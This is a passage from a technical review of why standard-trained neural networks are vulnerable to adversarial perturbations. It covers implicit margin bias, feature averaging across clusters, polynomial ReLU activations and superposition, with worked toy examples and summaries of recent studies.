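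Another assumption is that the network has room for every feature. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a 2026 study, examines toy models with too few dimensions to represent every feature without overlap. When 78 to 90 per cent of the features were absent from a typical input, adversarial training made the models drop more features than standard training did. Purification, by contrast, keeps the features and removes the dense mixtures from them. The results need not conflict, because the toy models represented every feature under either kind of training once at least 98 per cent were absent. In the worked example above, more than 99.98 per cent of the directions are absent, and the network has a neuron for each one.

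*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes instead that each class has one robust feature and a separate non-robust feature, located in different patches of the input. Standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, and an attacker succeeds by replacing the correct class's non-robust feature with another class's. Adversarial training then has to make the network rely on the robust features it had largely neglected. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, by contrast, the standard network has already learned the robust directions, and the non-robust feature is a faint sum of those directions.

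The small weight changes in the ResNet-34 favour Allen-Zhu and Li's version, while the gains from switching features off are easier to explain if some learned features are much more fragile than others. A real network could contain both. Neither theorem rules out other errors in the learned features, such as a neuron that averages the centres of several clusters.

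## How gradient descent merges features that a robust network keeps apart

On data made of well-separated clusters, standard training produces neurons that average the centres of several clusters, even though a much more robust network would fit the same data. These neurons can help to classify every ordinary input correctly and still be easy to exploit. Several theorems published since 2022 trace this to gradient descent's tendency to move towards particular networks among the many that fit the training data.

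### A hundred clusters and two labels

Take 100 cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{100}$, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Half have the label $+1$ and half $-1$, and every input lies exactly on a centre. One classifier adds up the signed centres:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{100} y_j\,\mu_j\cdot x .$$

At the centre $\mu_i$ every term except one is zero, so the output is $y_i$ and the prediction is correct. An attacker can then move the input by 0.01 along each of the 100 centres, choosing the direction that pushes the output away from $y_i$. Because the centres are at right angles, these moves combine into a step of length $0.01\times\sqrt{100}=0.1$. Together they shift the output by $100\times0.01=1$, which brings it to zero. A slightly longer step in the same direction flips the prediction.

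A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest centre is much harder to fool. The centres are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart and the boundary between two of them lies halfway, so the attacker has to move the input by about 0.71. With $k$ clusters instead of 100, a perturbation of size $1/\sqrt k$ fools the signed sum, while fooling the nearest-centre rule still takes one of about 0.71.

### Why a large margin need not mean a large distance

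The theorems concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons,

$$f(\theta,x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. The loss is logistic or exponential, for example $e^{-y f(\theta,x)}$. Such a loss never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights after the network has classified every training example correctly. Doubling all of $\theta$ multiplies the output by four and changes no prediction. The predictions therefore depend only on the direction of $\theta$.

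Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, worked out which directions training can end in. If training with very small steps gets every training example right, $\theta$ converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta,x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i .$$

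A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution. The problem is equivalent to making the smallest value of $y_i f(\theta,x_i)$, called the margin, as large as possible for weights of a given length. Researchers call the tendency an implicit bias because the loss contains no term that favours small weights.

For a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x$, a large margin means a large distance from the decision boundary. An input with output 1 lies $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so the shortest $w$ gives the greatest distance. For this kind of reason, Lyu and Li discussed longer training as a possible way to make networks more robust. In a network, however, the distance depends on how quickly the output changes with the input, which the length of the parameter vector $\theta$ does not measure.

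Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with two networks, which carry over to the 100 clusters. Both have one neuron for each centre, and both output exactly $y_i$ at $\mu_i$:

$$\sum_j y_j\max(0,\,2\mu_j\cdot x-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j y_j\max(0,\,\mu_j\cdot x).$$

In the network with thresholds, on the left, an input at $\mu_i$ activates one neuron. The other 99 stay off until the attacker has moved the input by 0.5 towards one of their centres, so no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can flip the prediction. In the network without thresholds, any movement towards the centres of the other 99 neurons switches them on. Moving the input by 0.02 towards each of the 50 centres with the opposite label activates 50 opposing neurons and cancels the output. The total length of this step is only $0.02\times\sqrt{50}\approx0.14$.

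The fragile network nevertheless has the larger margin relative to the length of $\theta$. The squared length of $\theta$ is 200 for the fragile network, which has no thresholds, and 600 for the robust network, which has them. A neuron with threshold $b$ needs an incoming weight of length $1+b$ to keep its output at 1, so every threshold lengthens $\theta$. Shortening the weights therefore removes the thresholds that keep small perturbations from activating the wrong neurons.

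### From training examples to new ones

Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point is fragile in this way when the training inputs are nearly at right angles. They consider $m$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, with at least a fraction $c$ of them in each class, and require

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

where $p$ is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different inputs. Then one vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and of length at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, flips every training example when the attacker subtracts $y_i z$ from $x_i$. But if no inner product exceeds $d/2$, some network with $m$ neurons classifies the same examples correctly and withstands any perturbation of length up to $\sqrt d/8$. With $p$ and $c$ fixed and $m$ proportional to $d$, the first length stays bounded while the second grows without limit.

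The proof starts from the first-order conditions, which make each neuron's incoming weights a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. An input's coefficient is positive if its label matches the sign of the neuron's output weight, and negative otherwise. For a positive example, a step against $\sum_i y_i x_i$ therefore lowers the pre-activation of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises that of every neuron with a negative one. Some of the neurons with negative output weights may start inactive, but the conditions limit how far below their activation thresholds they can be. A short first part of the step activates them, and the rest pushes the network's output below zero.

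This theorem covers only training examples, and only when there are few of them relative to the dimension. Vardi and colleagues' experiments used larger training sets, with up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92 per cent of the examples ended with margins within 10 per cent of the smallest. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped all of those, and its length barely changed when the width went from 100 to 8,000 neurons. However, the labels were random, so there was no pattern for these networks to generalise.

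Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new examples and to much larger training sets. Their inputs come from $k$ Gaussian clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$. The noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most 1 in each coordinate, so an input may lie as far from its centre as the centre lies from the origin. The clusters have to be few enough and close enough to right angles:

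$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d+1}{10}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and randomly chosen centres, this allows about $\sqrt d$ clusters, up to logarithmic factors. If the number of training examples is at least $k\ln^2 d$ and below a bound that grows faster than any power of $d$, every stationary point very probably classifies new examples correctly. A perturbation along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ changes the predicted class of nearly all of them. Its length is of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, where $c$ is the smaller class's share of the clusters. Frei and colleagues also construct an equally accurate network, with one thresholded neuron per cluster, that withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

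The adversarial direction depends on the clusters and their labels, not on the trained network, so an attack made for one network transfers to any other network that training could produce. The starting weights don't matter either, provided training reaches a small loss. Frei and colleagues stress that their networks are in the feature-learning regime, whereas the lazy-regime theorem of Wang and colleagues depends on a steep random function left over from initialisation.

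They also compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight ($\sigma=1/\sqrt d$), this rule is accurate and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, so even a very simple learning method can produce a robust classifier from the training set. On such data, standard feature learning adds vulnerability that an attainable alternative would avoid.

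These results describe the end point of training, which a network may approach very slowly, so they don't establish what an ordinary training run produces. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a case in which margin maximisation does lead to the most robust boundary. A network with two neurons learns to separate the points $-1$ and $1$. The boundary moves towards the ideal position of 0, but after $t$ steps its distance from 0 is generally still of order $1/\ln t$. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues had to raise the learning rate by 10 per cent every 100 steps to get close to the end point.

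### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed the weights through a finite number of training steps. Their data are similar, with $k$ centres exactly at right angles and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. They fix the output weights, start the other weights very close to zero, and use a number of neurons proportional to $k$. They prove that every neuron with a positive output weight comes to have incoming weights

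$$w\approx\lambda\sum_{j:\,y_j=+1}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the same for all neurons. The neurons with negative output weights learn the corresponding sum for the other class. However many neurons the network has, it then behaves like a network of two, one for each class average. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect, and robust accuracy is close to zero at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

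The gradient may explain why the neurons average over clusters. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero on every example, so all examples count about equally in the gradient. The noise in an input has about the same norm as its cluster's centre, so a neuron with random weights is active on some examples from almost every cluster. Training pulls a positive neuron towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. All the positive clusters share one label, so the neuron moves towards all of them together.

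Feature averaging distorts a network's features much more than a dense mixture does, which adds only a faint trace of other directions to a neuron that points almost entirely along one. With feature averaging, no neuron represents an individual cluster, so purifying the network's features would mean replacing them.

The theorem needs a dimension of order $k^{10}$ or more, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is 1. So Li, Pan and colleagues also tested ten clusters, five in each class, in 3,072 dimensions and found the predicted averages. To test images, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network and trained only that network. They used the average activation for each original class as its feature. After training with the two merged labels, each neuron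 group's weights had nearly equal cosine similarity to the features of all five original classes under its label.

This image experiment shows merging only in the last layers, on top of a representation that the earlier training had already shaped. The measurement is also somewhat biased towards showing merging, because Li, Pan and colleagues divided the binary network's neurons into groups of three and averaged the weights in each group. Three neurons that each responded to a different class would have looked partly merged. But they could not have looked equally similar to all five classes, so the grouping does not explain the whole pattern.

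### Finer labels

If training on two labels doesn't push a network to separate the clusters in a class, training on more detailed labels might. Li, Pan and colleagues trained a network with $k$ outputs to predict which cluster an input came from. Each training input from cluster $j$ raises output $j$ and lowers all the others. They prove that the neurons feeding output $j$ align with $\mu_j$ alone.

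To recover the two original classes, they convert the outputs to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the output. They then subtract the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

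The exponential matters as much as the separated features. Suppose that in the 100-cluster example each output is $20\max(0,\mu_j\cdot x)$. At a centre, the correct cluster contributes $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and each other cluster contributes 1. Moving the input by 0.02 towards each of the 50 opposing centres defeated the network without thresholds, but here it raises their contributions only to about 1.5 each, so the decision follows the nearest centre almost exactly.

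Li, Pan and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, labeling the images with either the ten original classes or two merged ones (odd and even digits for MNIST). They tested all the networks on the two-class task with $\ell_2$ PGD attacks. Training with ten labels gave higher robust accuracy on both datasets and on the synthetic clusters.

In these tests, however, they combined the ten outputs without the softmax, adding those for one class and subtracting those for the other. With ten ideal unit clusters, merged features fail at a step of 0.32. Separated features fail at 0.41 when combined this way, but would hold until about 0.71 with a sharp softmax. The tests on synthetic data may therefore understate how much robustness the finer labels made possible.

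Detailed labels do not guarantee that a network keeps features apart. Li, Pan and colleagues construct a network that predicts the clusters with almost no loss, but whose weights for output $j$ are $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all cluster centres in the same class. This network is as fragile, up to a constant, as one that learned only averages. Gradient descent does not reach this network from small starting weights, so the implicit bias that merges features when there are two labels helps to separate them when there are $k$.

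The experiment is an imperfect comparison for standard training because its finer labels add information that the original training set lacks. Its result therefore does not show that there was a better way to learn from the two labels alone. Changing the activation function tests that more directly.

### An activation function that favours separation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clusters, the two labels and standard training, and changed how a neuron responds. They had conjectured that ordinary ReLU networks learn class averages, which Li, Pan and colleagues then proved in their own setting. Their alternative, the polynomial ReLU, gives neuron $j$ the output

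$$v_j\,\frac{\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}} .$$

With $p=1$ this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. With a larger $p$ and an input of length 1, its output is the ordinary response times the cosine of the angle between $w_j$ and $x$, raised to the power $p-1$. Inputs at a wide angle to $w_j$ then have little effect.

The same factor changes what the neuron learns. Early in training, each cluster that activates a positive neuron pulls the neuron towards it if the cluster's label is positive and pushes it away if the label is negative, with a strength proportional to the cosine raised to the power $p-1$. Suppose a neuron starts with a cosine of 0.3 to one positive centre and 0.1 to another. With $p=1$ both pull equally, and the neuron moves towards their average. With $p=2$ the pulls have the same ratio as the cosines, so that ratio stays the same. With $p=3$ the nearer centre pulls nine times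 as strongly, so the neuron's small initial tilt towards it grows.

Min and Vidal prove part of this account for training data that consist of the exact centres. During the early phase, when $p=1$, a positive neuron that comes close to the class average stays close. When $p$ is at least 3, no neuron outside a small neighbourhood of the average can enter it. They also prove that the critical radius is $1/\sqrt K$ for the classifier built from class averages, where $K$ is the number of clusters, and $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$ for the classifier built from separate centres with $p\ge2$. In 2024 they could only conjecture that full training reaches these two classifiers. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025), they proved that standard training without adversarial examples finds an optimally robust classifier on such mixtures when the network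 uses a polynomial ReLU.

In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks of 2,000 neurons learned only the two class averages when $p=1$ but all ten cluster centres when $p=3$. Min and Vidal also trained networks of 500 neurons to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Robust accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack rose with $p$, and clean accuracy was slightly better than with an ordinary ReLU.

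The neurons in the MNIST networks did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain their robustness. Min and Vidal found that the hidden activations were spread over more dimensions when $p$ was larger, and they suggest that this explains the robustness. The networks were also more robust when they learned all ten digits with separate labels, a task without hidden subclasses, so part of the benefit may come from the new response function itself.

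### Moved features or unseparated features?

Networks with ordinary ReLU neurons and networks with polynomial ReLU neurons both change their features during training, but only the ordinary ones become fragile on this data. Feature change is therefore not enough to cause fragility. It isn't necessary either, because the linear classifier given by the signed sum of the cluster centres is also fragile, and it works on the raw inputs without learning features. The proof by Frei and colleagues in effect shows that the trained ReLU network, like this linear classifier, is sensitive to all $k$ cluster directions at once.

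A model with fixed features can keep the clusters apart or merge them, depending on the kernel width. A Gaussian kernel machine that stores the 100 centres gives centre $\mu_j$ a weight proportional to $\exp(2\gamma\,\mu_j\cdot x)$. With $\gamma=10$, the machine almost reproduces the softmax classifier above and withstands perturbations of size up to about 0.71. With $\gamma=0.1$, the kernel is nearly linear over the relevant distances, and the machine fails at a perturbation size of about 0.11.

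The fixed kernel of a ReLU network lies between these. The kernel that Tsilivis and Kempe used is zero for two inputs at right angles, but its slope there is half as steep as its slope along the stored input. Small moves towards many centres therefore add up, as they do for the signed sum, but at about half the rate. The table compares the classifiers on the noise-free example.

| Classifier for the 100 clusters | Features | Step that flips the prediction |
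|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of the centres | Fixed | 0.10 |
| Gaussian kernel, $\gamma=0.1$ | Fixed | 0.11 |
| NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer | Fixed | 0.19 |
| Gaussian kernel, $\gamma=10$ | Fixed | 0.71 |
| Two ReLU neurons, one per class average | Learned in standard training | 0.10 |
| 100 ReLU neurons without thresholds | Built by hand | 0.14 |
| 100 ReLU neurons with thresholds | Built by hand | 0.50 |
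| 100 polynomial neurons, $p=3$ | Learned in standard training | 0.71 |

On this example, learning features makes an ordinary ReLU network about twice as easy to fool as its own fixed kernel. But the perturbation needed to fool either model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of clusters, because both models add up small responses to many clusters. Feature learning could have prevented this decline, but it did not with two labels and ordinary ReLU neurons.

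Separating the directions of the weights makes the network only slightly more robust, since without thresholds it still fails at a step of 0.14. Suppressing weak responses does not help by itself. Cubing the outputs of the two averaging neurons does not change which is larger, so the network still fails at 0.10. A robust network needs a separate response to each cluster and a way to keep weak responses to the other clusters from accumulating, such as a threshold, a power or a softmax.

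Features also merge more readily when they are similar. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studied regression on $k$ hidden directions and did not measure robustness. When the directions are nearly orthogonal, the solution that averages them is a saddle point, which training can leave. Once their correlation passes a threshold of the form $c/(c+k)$, the average becomes a minimum. Real image features are often correlated, so separating them may be harder than the orthogonal examples suggest.

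The number of merged features limits how much vulnerability this mechanism can explain. With ten clusters, averaging reduces the critical step from 0.71 to 0.32, which would still be a visible change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if they are typically around 0.5, its length is about 28. The perturbations that Ilyas and colleagues used had a length of at most 0.5, or about 1.8 per cent of that. For $1/\sqrt k$ to be that small, a network would have to merge about 3,072 orthogonal clusters, as many as the image has dimensions. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine many small, local features into one fragile feature, which would bring the number of merged features closer to 3,072. In their image experiments, however, they measured only the merging of whole classes.

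## Vulnerability from features that share neurons

The ReLU networks in the cluster examples merge features even when they have neurons to spare. Features can also overlap because a layer has too few neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that a layer represents by a direction in its activity. A layer of 500 neurons has 500 dimensions, so at most 500 features can have directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition.

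### Three features in a plane

Take a layer of two neurons that stores three features. Their directions $w_1,w_2,w_3$ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If the features have strengths $x_1,x_2,x_3$, the layer's activity is $h=x_1w_1+x_2w_2+x_3w_3$. The next layer reads feature 1 by projecting $h$ onto $w_1$, and since the cosine of 120 degrees is $-\tfrac12$, it obtains

$$w_1\cdot h = x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3 .$$

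Activating feature 2 at strength 1 therefore lowers the readouts of the other two features by 0.5. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference.

Sharing neurons does little harm on ordinary inputs. If only feature 2 is present, the readouts are $-\tfrac12$, 1 and $-\tfrac12$, and a ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero. Where features overlap positively, a small negative bias can also remove the unwanted signal. Errors appear when two features are present together, since each then reads $\tfrac12$ instead of 1. But if each feature independently occurs in 1 per cent of inputs, a given pair occurs together in only 1 in 10,000. Storing the third feature is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. When features were dense, Elhage and colleagues' networks stored only as many as they had dimensions.

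An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs almost never contain. To lower the readout of feature 1, the attacker reduces feature 1 and raises features 2 and 3 each by half as much. A perturbation of length $t$ then lowers the readout by $\sqrt{1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14}\,t\approx1.22t$, compared with $t$ if the features did not overlap.

The gain is larger when more features share the space. Suppose 401 features share about 80 dimensions, and every pair has an overlap of either 0.1 or -0.1. The attacker changes 400 of them by 0.01 each, a perturbation of length 0.2. Each change shifts the readout of the remaining feature by only 0.001, but together they shift it by $400\times0.01\times0.1=0.4$.

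For $n$ features spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the features, including itself, sum to $n/m$. An $\ell_2$ attack on one readout therefore gains a factor of $\sqrt{n/m}$, or 2.24 in this example. An $\ell_\infty$ attack, which may change every feature by the full radius, gains a factor of $1+400\times0.1=41$. By the $\ell_2$ measure, crowding in one layer would have to be extreme to explain the fragility of real networks. A layer would need 784 features per dimension to match the 28-fold sensitivity of the random linear model for MNIST-sized inputs.

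Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can exploit the overlaps again at each layer, so the effects compound. If the gains multiplied fully, four layers with five features per dimension would give a factor of 25. This is a high estimate, because the ReLUs and biases between layers remove some of the interference.

### How vulnerability varies with sparsity

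Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Elhage and colleagues varied how often features were absent and measured how much an $\ell_2$ perturbation one tenth as long as the average input could worsen the reconstruction. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse data because most outputs were zero, and a ReLU at zero passes no gradient. The team therefore calculated the best attack on each readout and kept the one that did the most damage.

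Vulnerability rose more than threefold as sparsity increased and superposition formed. It closely followed the number of features per dimension, which fits the calculation above, since the squared error in one readout grows by a factor of $n/m$. More training data would not remove this weakness, because overlapping features remain the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to apply the result to real networks because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

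Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a more conventional attack, which adds a little noise and then takes one gradient step. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in 10 to 100 per cent of inputs. Vulnerability again rose with sparsity and with features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the networks' features formed opposite pairs.

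An opposite pair packs two features into one dimension, so the dip shows that the number of features per dimension doesn't determine vulnerability by itself. The dip may occur because each feature overlaps with only one other, and always negatively. If one member of a pair is present, the other's readout is far below zero, and a small push can't bring it above zero.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so these experiments don't vary the overlap alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that this makes their result conservative, since sparse inputs activate fewer outputs and give an attacker fewer ways to attack. A more direct test would vary the model's capacity while keeping the kind of data the same.

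### Classifiers with too few dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which each input contains some evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the true label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to $m$ dimensions and computes a score for each class from them. Because the labelling rule is explicit, the researchers could recompute the true label after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the prediction changed and the true label did not.

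They trained networks with two or five dimensions and varied the number of classes per dimension. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at a radius of 0.2.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The task also gets harder from left to right, because more classes could have the largest total. But the number of classes can't explain the whole decline. Robust accuracy was 11.1 per cent with eight classes in two dimensions, but 87.2 per cent with ten classes in five dimensions. In a separate test with as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The network had learned directions at right angles to each other, and any perturbation that changed its prediction also changed the true label.

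In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. When directions overlap, an attack typically changes the evidence for many classes besides the two it is meant to swap.

They also report cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 between PGD attacks and the theoretically best perturbation. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. In a linear network, the gradient of the difference between two class scores is the same at every input, so PGD should find roughly the best direction whether or not the features overlap.

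The arrangement of the features also determined whether attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When a cyclic pattern of correlations pushed the networks towards the same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred. Accidental overlaps that differ from network to network could help to explain why Nakkiran's attacks fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, though nobody has tested this on his networks.

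These experiments show that superposition can cause vulnerability, at least in small networks built to demonstrate it. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

### Does widening a layer help?

If narrow layers force features to overlap, wider ones should be harder to attack. Stevinson and colleagues found this pattern in toy classifiers and ran a related experiment on images. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and inserted a linear layer of 2 to 10 dimensions before the final classification.

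The average overlap between class directions was 0.61 with two dimensions and 0.12 with ten, close to the $1/9$ that ten directions have when they are spread as far apart as possible. Overlap also predicted how attacks changed the scores of other classes. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between these changes and those predicted from the class directions was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

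The extra room barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The PGD attack used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. Corrupted images have ordinary defects such as blur and noise.

| Dimensions before the final layer | Clean images | Corrupted images | Images under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
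| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

Stevinson and colleagues use these numbers to argue that vulnerability doesn't simply reflect a lack of capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images rose with clean accuracy but accuracy under attack did not. The numbers are also evidence against overlap between class directions being a major source of vulnerability in these networks. Of the images that a network classified correctly before the attack, about 20 per cent survived it when the layer had two dimensions and 15 per cent when it had ten. Removing most of the overlap therefore changed which other classes an attack disturbed, but made the networks no harder to fool. However, the experiment widened only one layer, and features may still have overlapped in earlier layers.

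Stevinson and colleagues also increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in transformers trained without the narrow layer. This reduced the number of dimensions the activity effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between actual and predicted side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability in this way. But the correlation measures the pattern of an attack, not its success rate, and the image experiment above shows that the two don't always change together. Melamed and colleagues found that a similar penalty can make networks more robust to perturbations along directions in which the data never vary.

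There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that widening a network must make it less vulnerable. When Elhage and colleagues' networks had far more features available than they could store, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. The number of features per dimension stayed the same, and their measurements suggest that vulnerability should too. Widening helps only once there are no more features worth learning. The toy classifiers reach that point quickly because there are only $k$ classes. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that large models don't reach it, as they appear to represent more features as they grow.

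This makes the superposition account hard to refute by varying width alone. It is consistent with wider networks being more robust, because their features could share fewer neurons, and with their being no more robust, because they could have learned more features. A convincing test on real networks would also have to count the features, and no reliable method for that exists.

Some networks are vulnerable even though their features don't need to share neurons. Vardi and colleagues' widest networks had at least eight times as many neurons as input dimensions, yet they were about as easy to fool as the narrow ones. Their vulnerability must therefore have another source, such as the bias towards small weights.

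### Why a fall in superposition doesn't show that it was the cause

Superposition causes vulnerability if changing the overlap between features, with other things equal, changes robustness. Gorton and Lewis also tested a different claim, that adversarial training reduces superposition. They trained the same toy networks on equal parts clean and perturbed inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than those trained without perturbed inputs. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was about half as large with adversarial training.

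Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with $\ell_2$ perturbation radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can directly count the features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each input. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

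One alternative is that the robust networks represent fewer properties of the image. Suppose activity varies along 20 mutually perpendicular directions in one layer and 200 in another. An autoencoder limited to 32 directions per input can reconstruct the first layer's activity exactly but usually not the second's, although neither layer contains superposition.

They also found that images attacked with PGD activated an average of 351 dictionary directions in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for clean images. An attack that works through many overlapping features should have this effect. However, images attacked with the fast gradient sign method activated only 128, and an autoencoder trained on clean images might activate more directions for any unfamiliar input.

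Even if adversarial training reduces superposition, that doesn't show that superposition caused the vulnerability. The training could make a network robust in some other way and reduce superposition as a side effect.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* describes how this could happen. In its most informative experiment, a toy network with 20 dimensions had to reconstruct 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong features 30 times as large. At every sparsity tested, adversarial training removed all 70 weak features and kept all 30 strong ones. When 88 or 90 per cent of features were absent from a typical input, standard training kept all 100, so adversarial training cut the number of features per dimension from 5 to 1.5.

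The sizes of the features largely explain this result. With 90 per cent of features absent, a weak feature has a strength of about 0.19 when present. The attack radius was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.95, which is about five times what an attacker needs to erase or fake a weak feature. Ignoring all 70 weak features loses less than 1 per cent of the squared signal. Giving the network 100 dimensions would remove all the overlap, but the weak features would be just as easy to fake, so adversarial training could drop them for the same reason. The network could then become more robust with no superposition before or after adversarial training.

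The paper also reports that the dropped features overlapped more harmfully with the others than the kept ones did. But it counts a feature as dropped when its weight vector is shorter than 0.01, then rescales the weight vectors before measuring overlap. The direction of such a short vector may be mostly left over from training, so this measurement is weak evidence about why the network dropped the feature.

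Gorton and Lewis's measure has a different weakness. They estimate the number of features from the sum of the squared weights, so shrinking every weight by 10 per cent lowers the estimate by 19 per cent, even if the network still stores every feature in the same arrangement. They did find very similar arrangements with and without adversarial training. The 2026 paper counts the dropped features separately, so shrinkage can't explain the whole effect it reports.

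Two further results suggest that robustness and superposition are only loosely linked. Many of Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained networks were more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Elhage and colleagues had also used adversarial training, but needed attacks 80 per cent as large as the input to eliminate superposition entirely. A network can therefore become robust to ordinary perturbations while many of its features still overlap.

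### Overlap without a shortage of room

Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures also consist of many small overlaps that an attacker can add up, but the mixtures form even when the data directions are at right angles and each can have its own neuron. In the worked example with a million directions, any two neurons with mixtures overlap by about 0.02. Someone who measured only the weights could mistake this overlap for superposition.

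The two accounts make different predictions. With dense mixtures, one perturbation direction works on nearly every input, whereas in the three-feature example the best attack direction differs for each readout. Adding neurons would reduce crowding if the number of features stayed the same, but it would not remove dense mixtures. Adversarial training should drop features if they are crowded or weak, whereas purification keeps them and removes the mixtures.

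The toy reconstruction experiments can separate the two causes because they have no labels. Each output has to match its own feature, and the features are independent, so training doesn't reward a neuron for picking up traces of the others. The overlap comes from having too few neurons to represent each feature separately. In an image classifier, both causes can operate at once, and measurements of overlap or transfer alone can't separate them.

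### Networks whose hidden features never change

Overlap doesn't require feature learning. A layer with random weights gives each input coordinate a random direction, and two random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt m$. With 100 coordinates in 20 dimensions, one coordinate's squared overlaps with all 100, including itself, add up to about 5.95, compared with 5 for an even arrangement. If the next layer reads each coordinate along its own direction, an $\ell_2$ attack gains a factor of 2.44 with the random arrangement and 2.24 with the even one. Training that spreads the same features more evenly therefore makes the layer slightly harder to attack. Training can also drop some features to make room for others, which a fixed random layer can't do.

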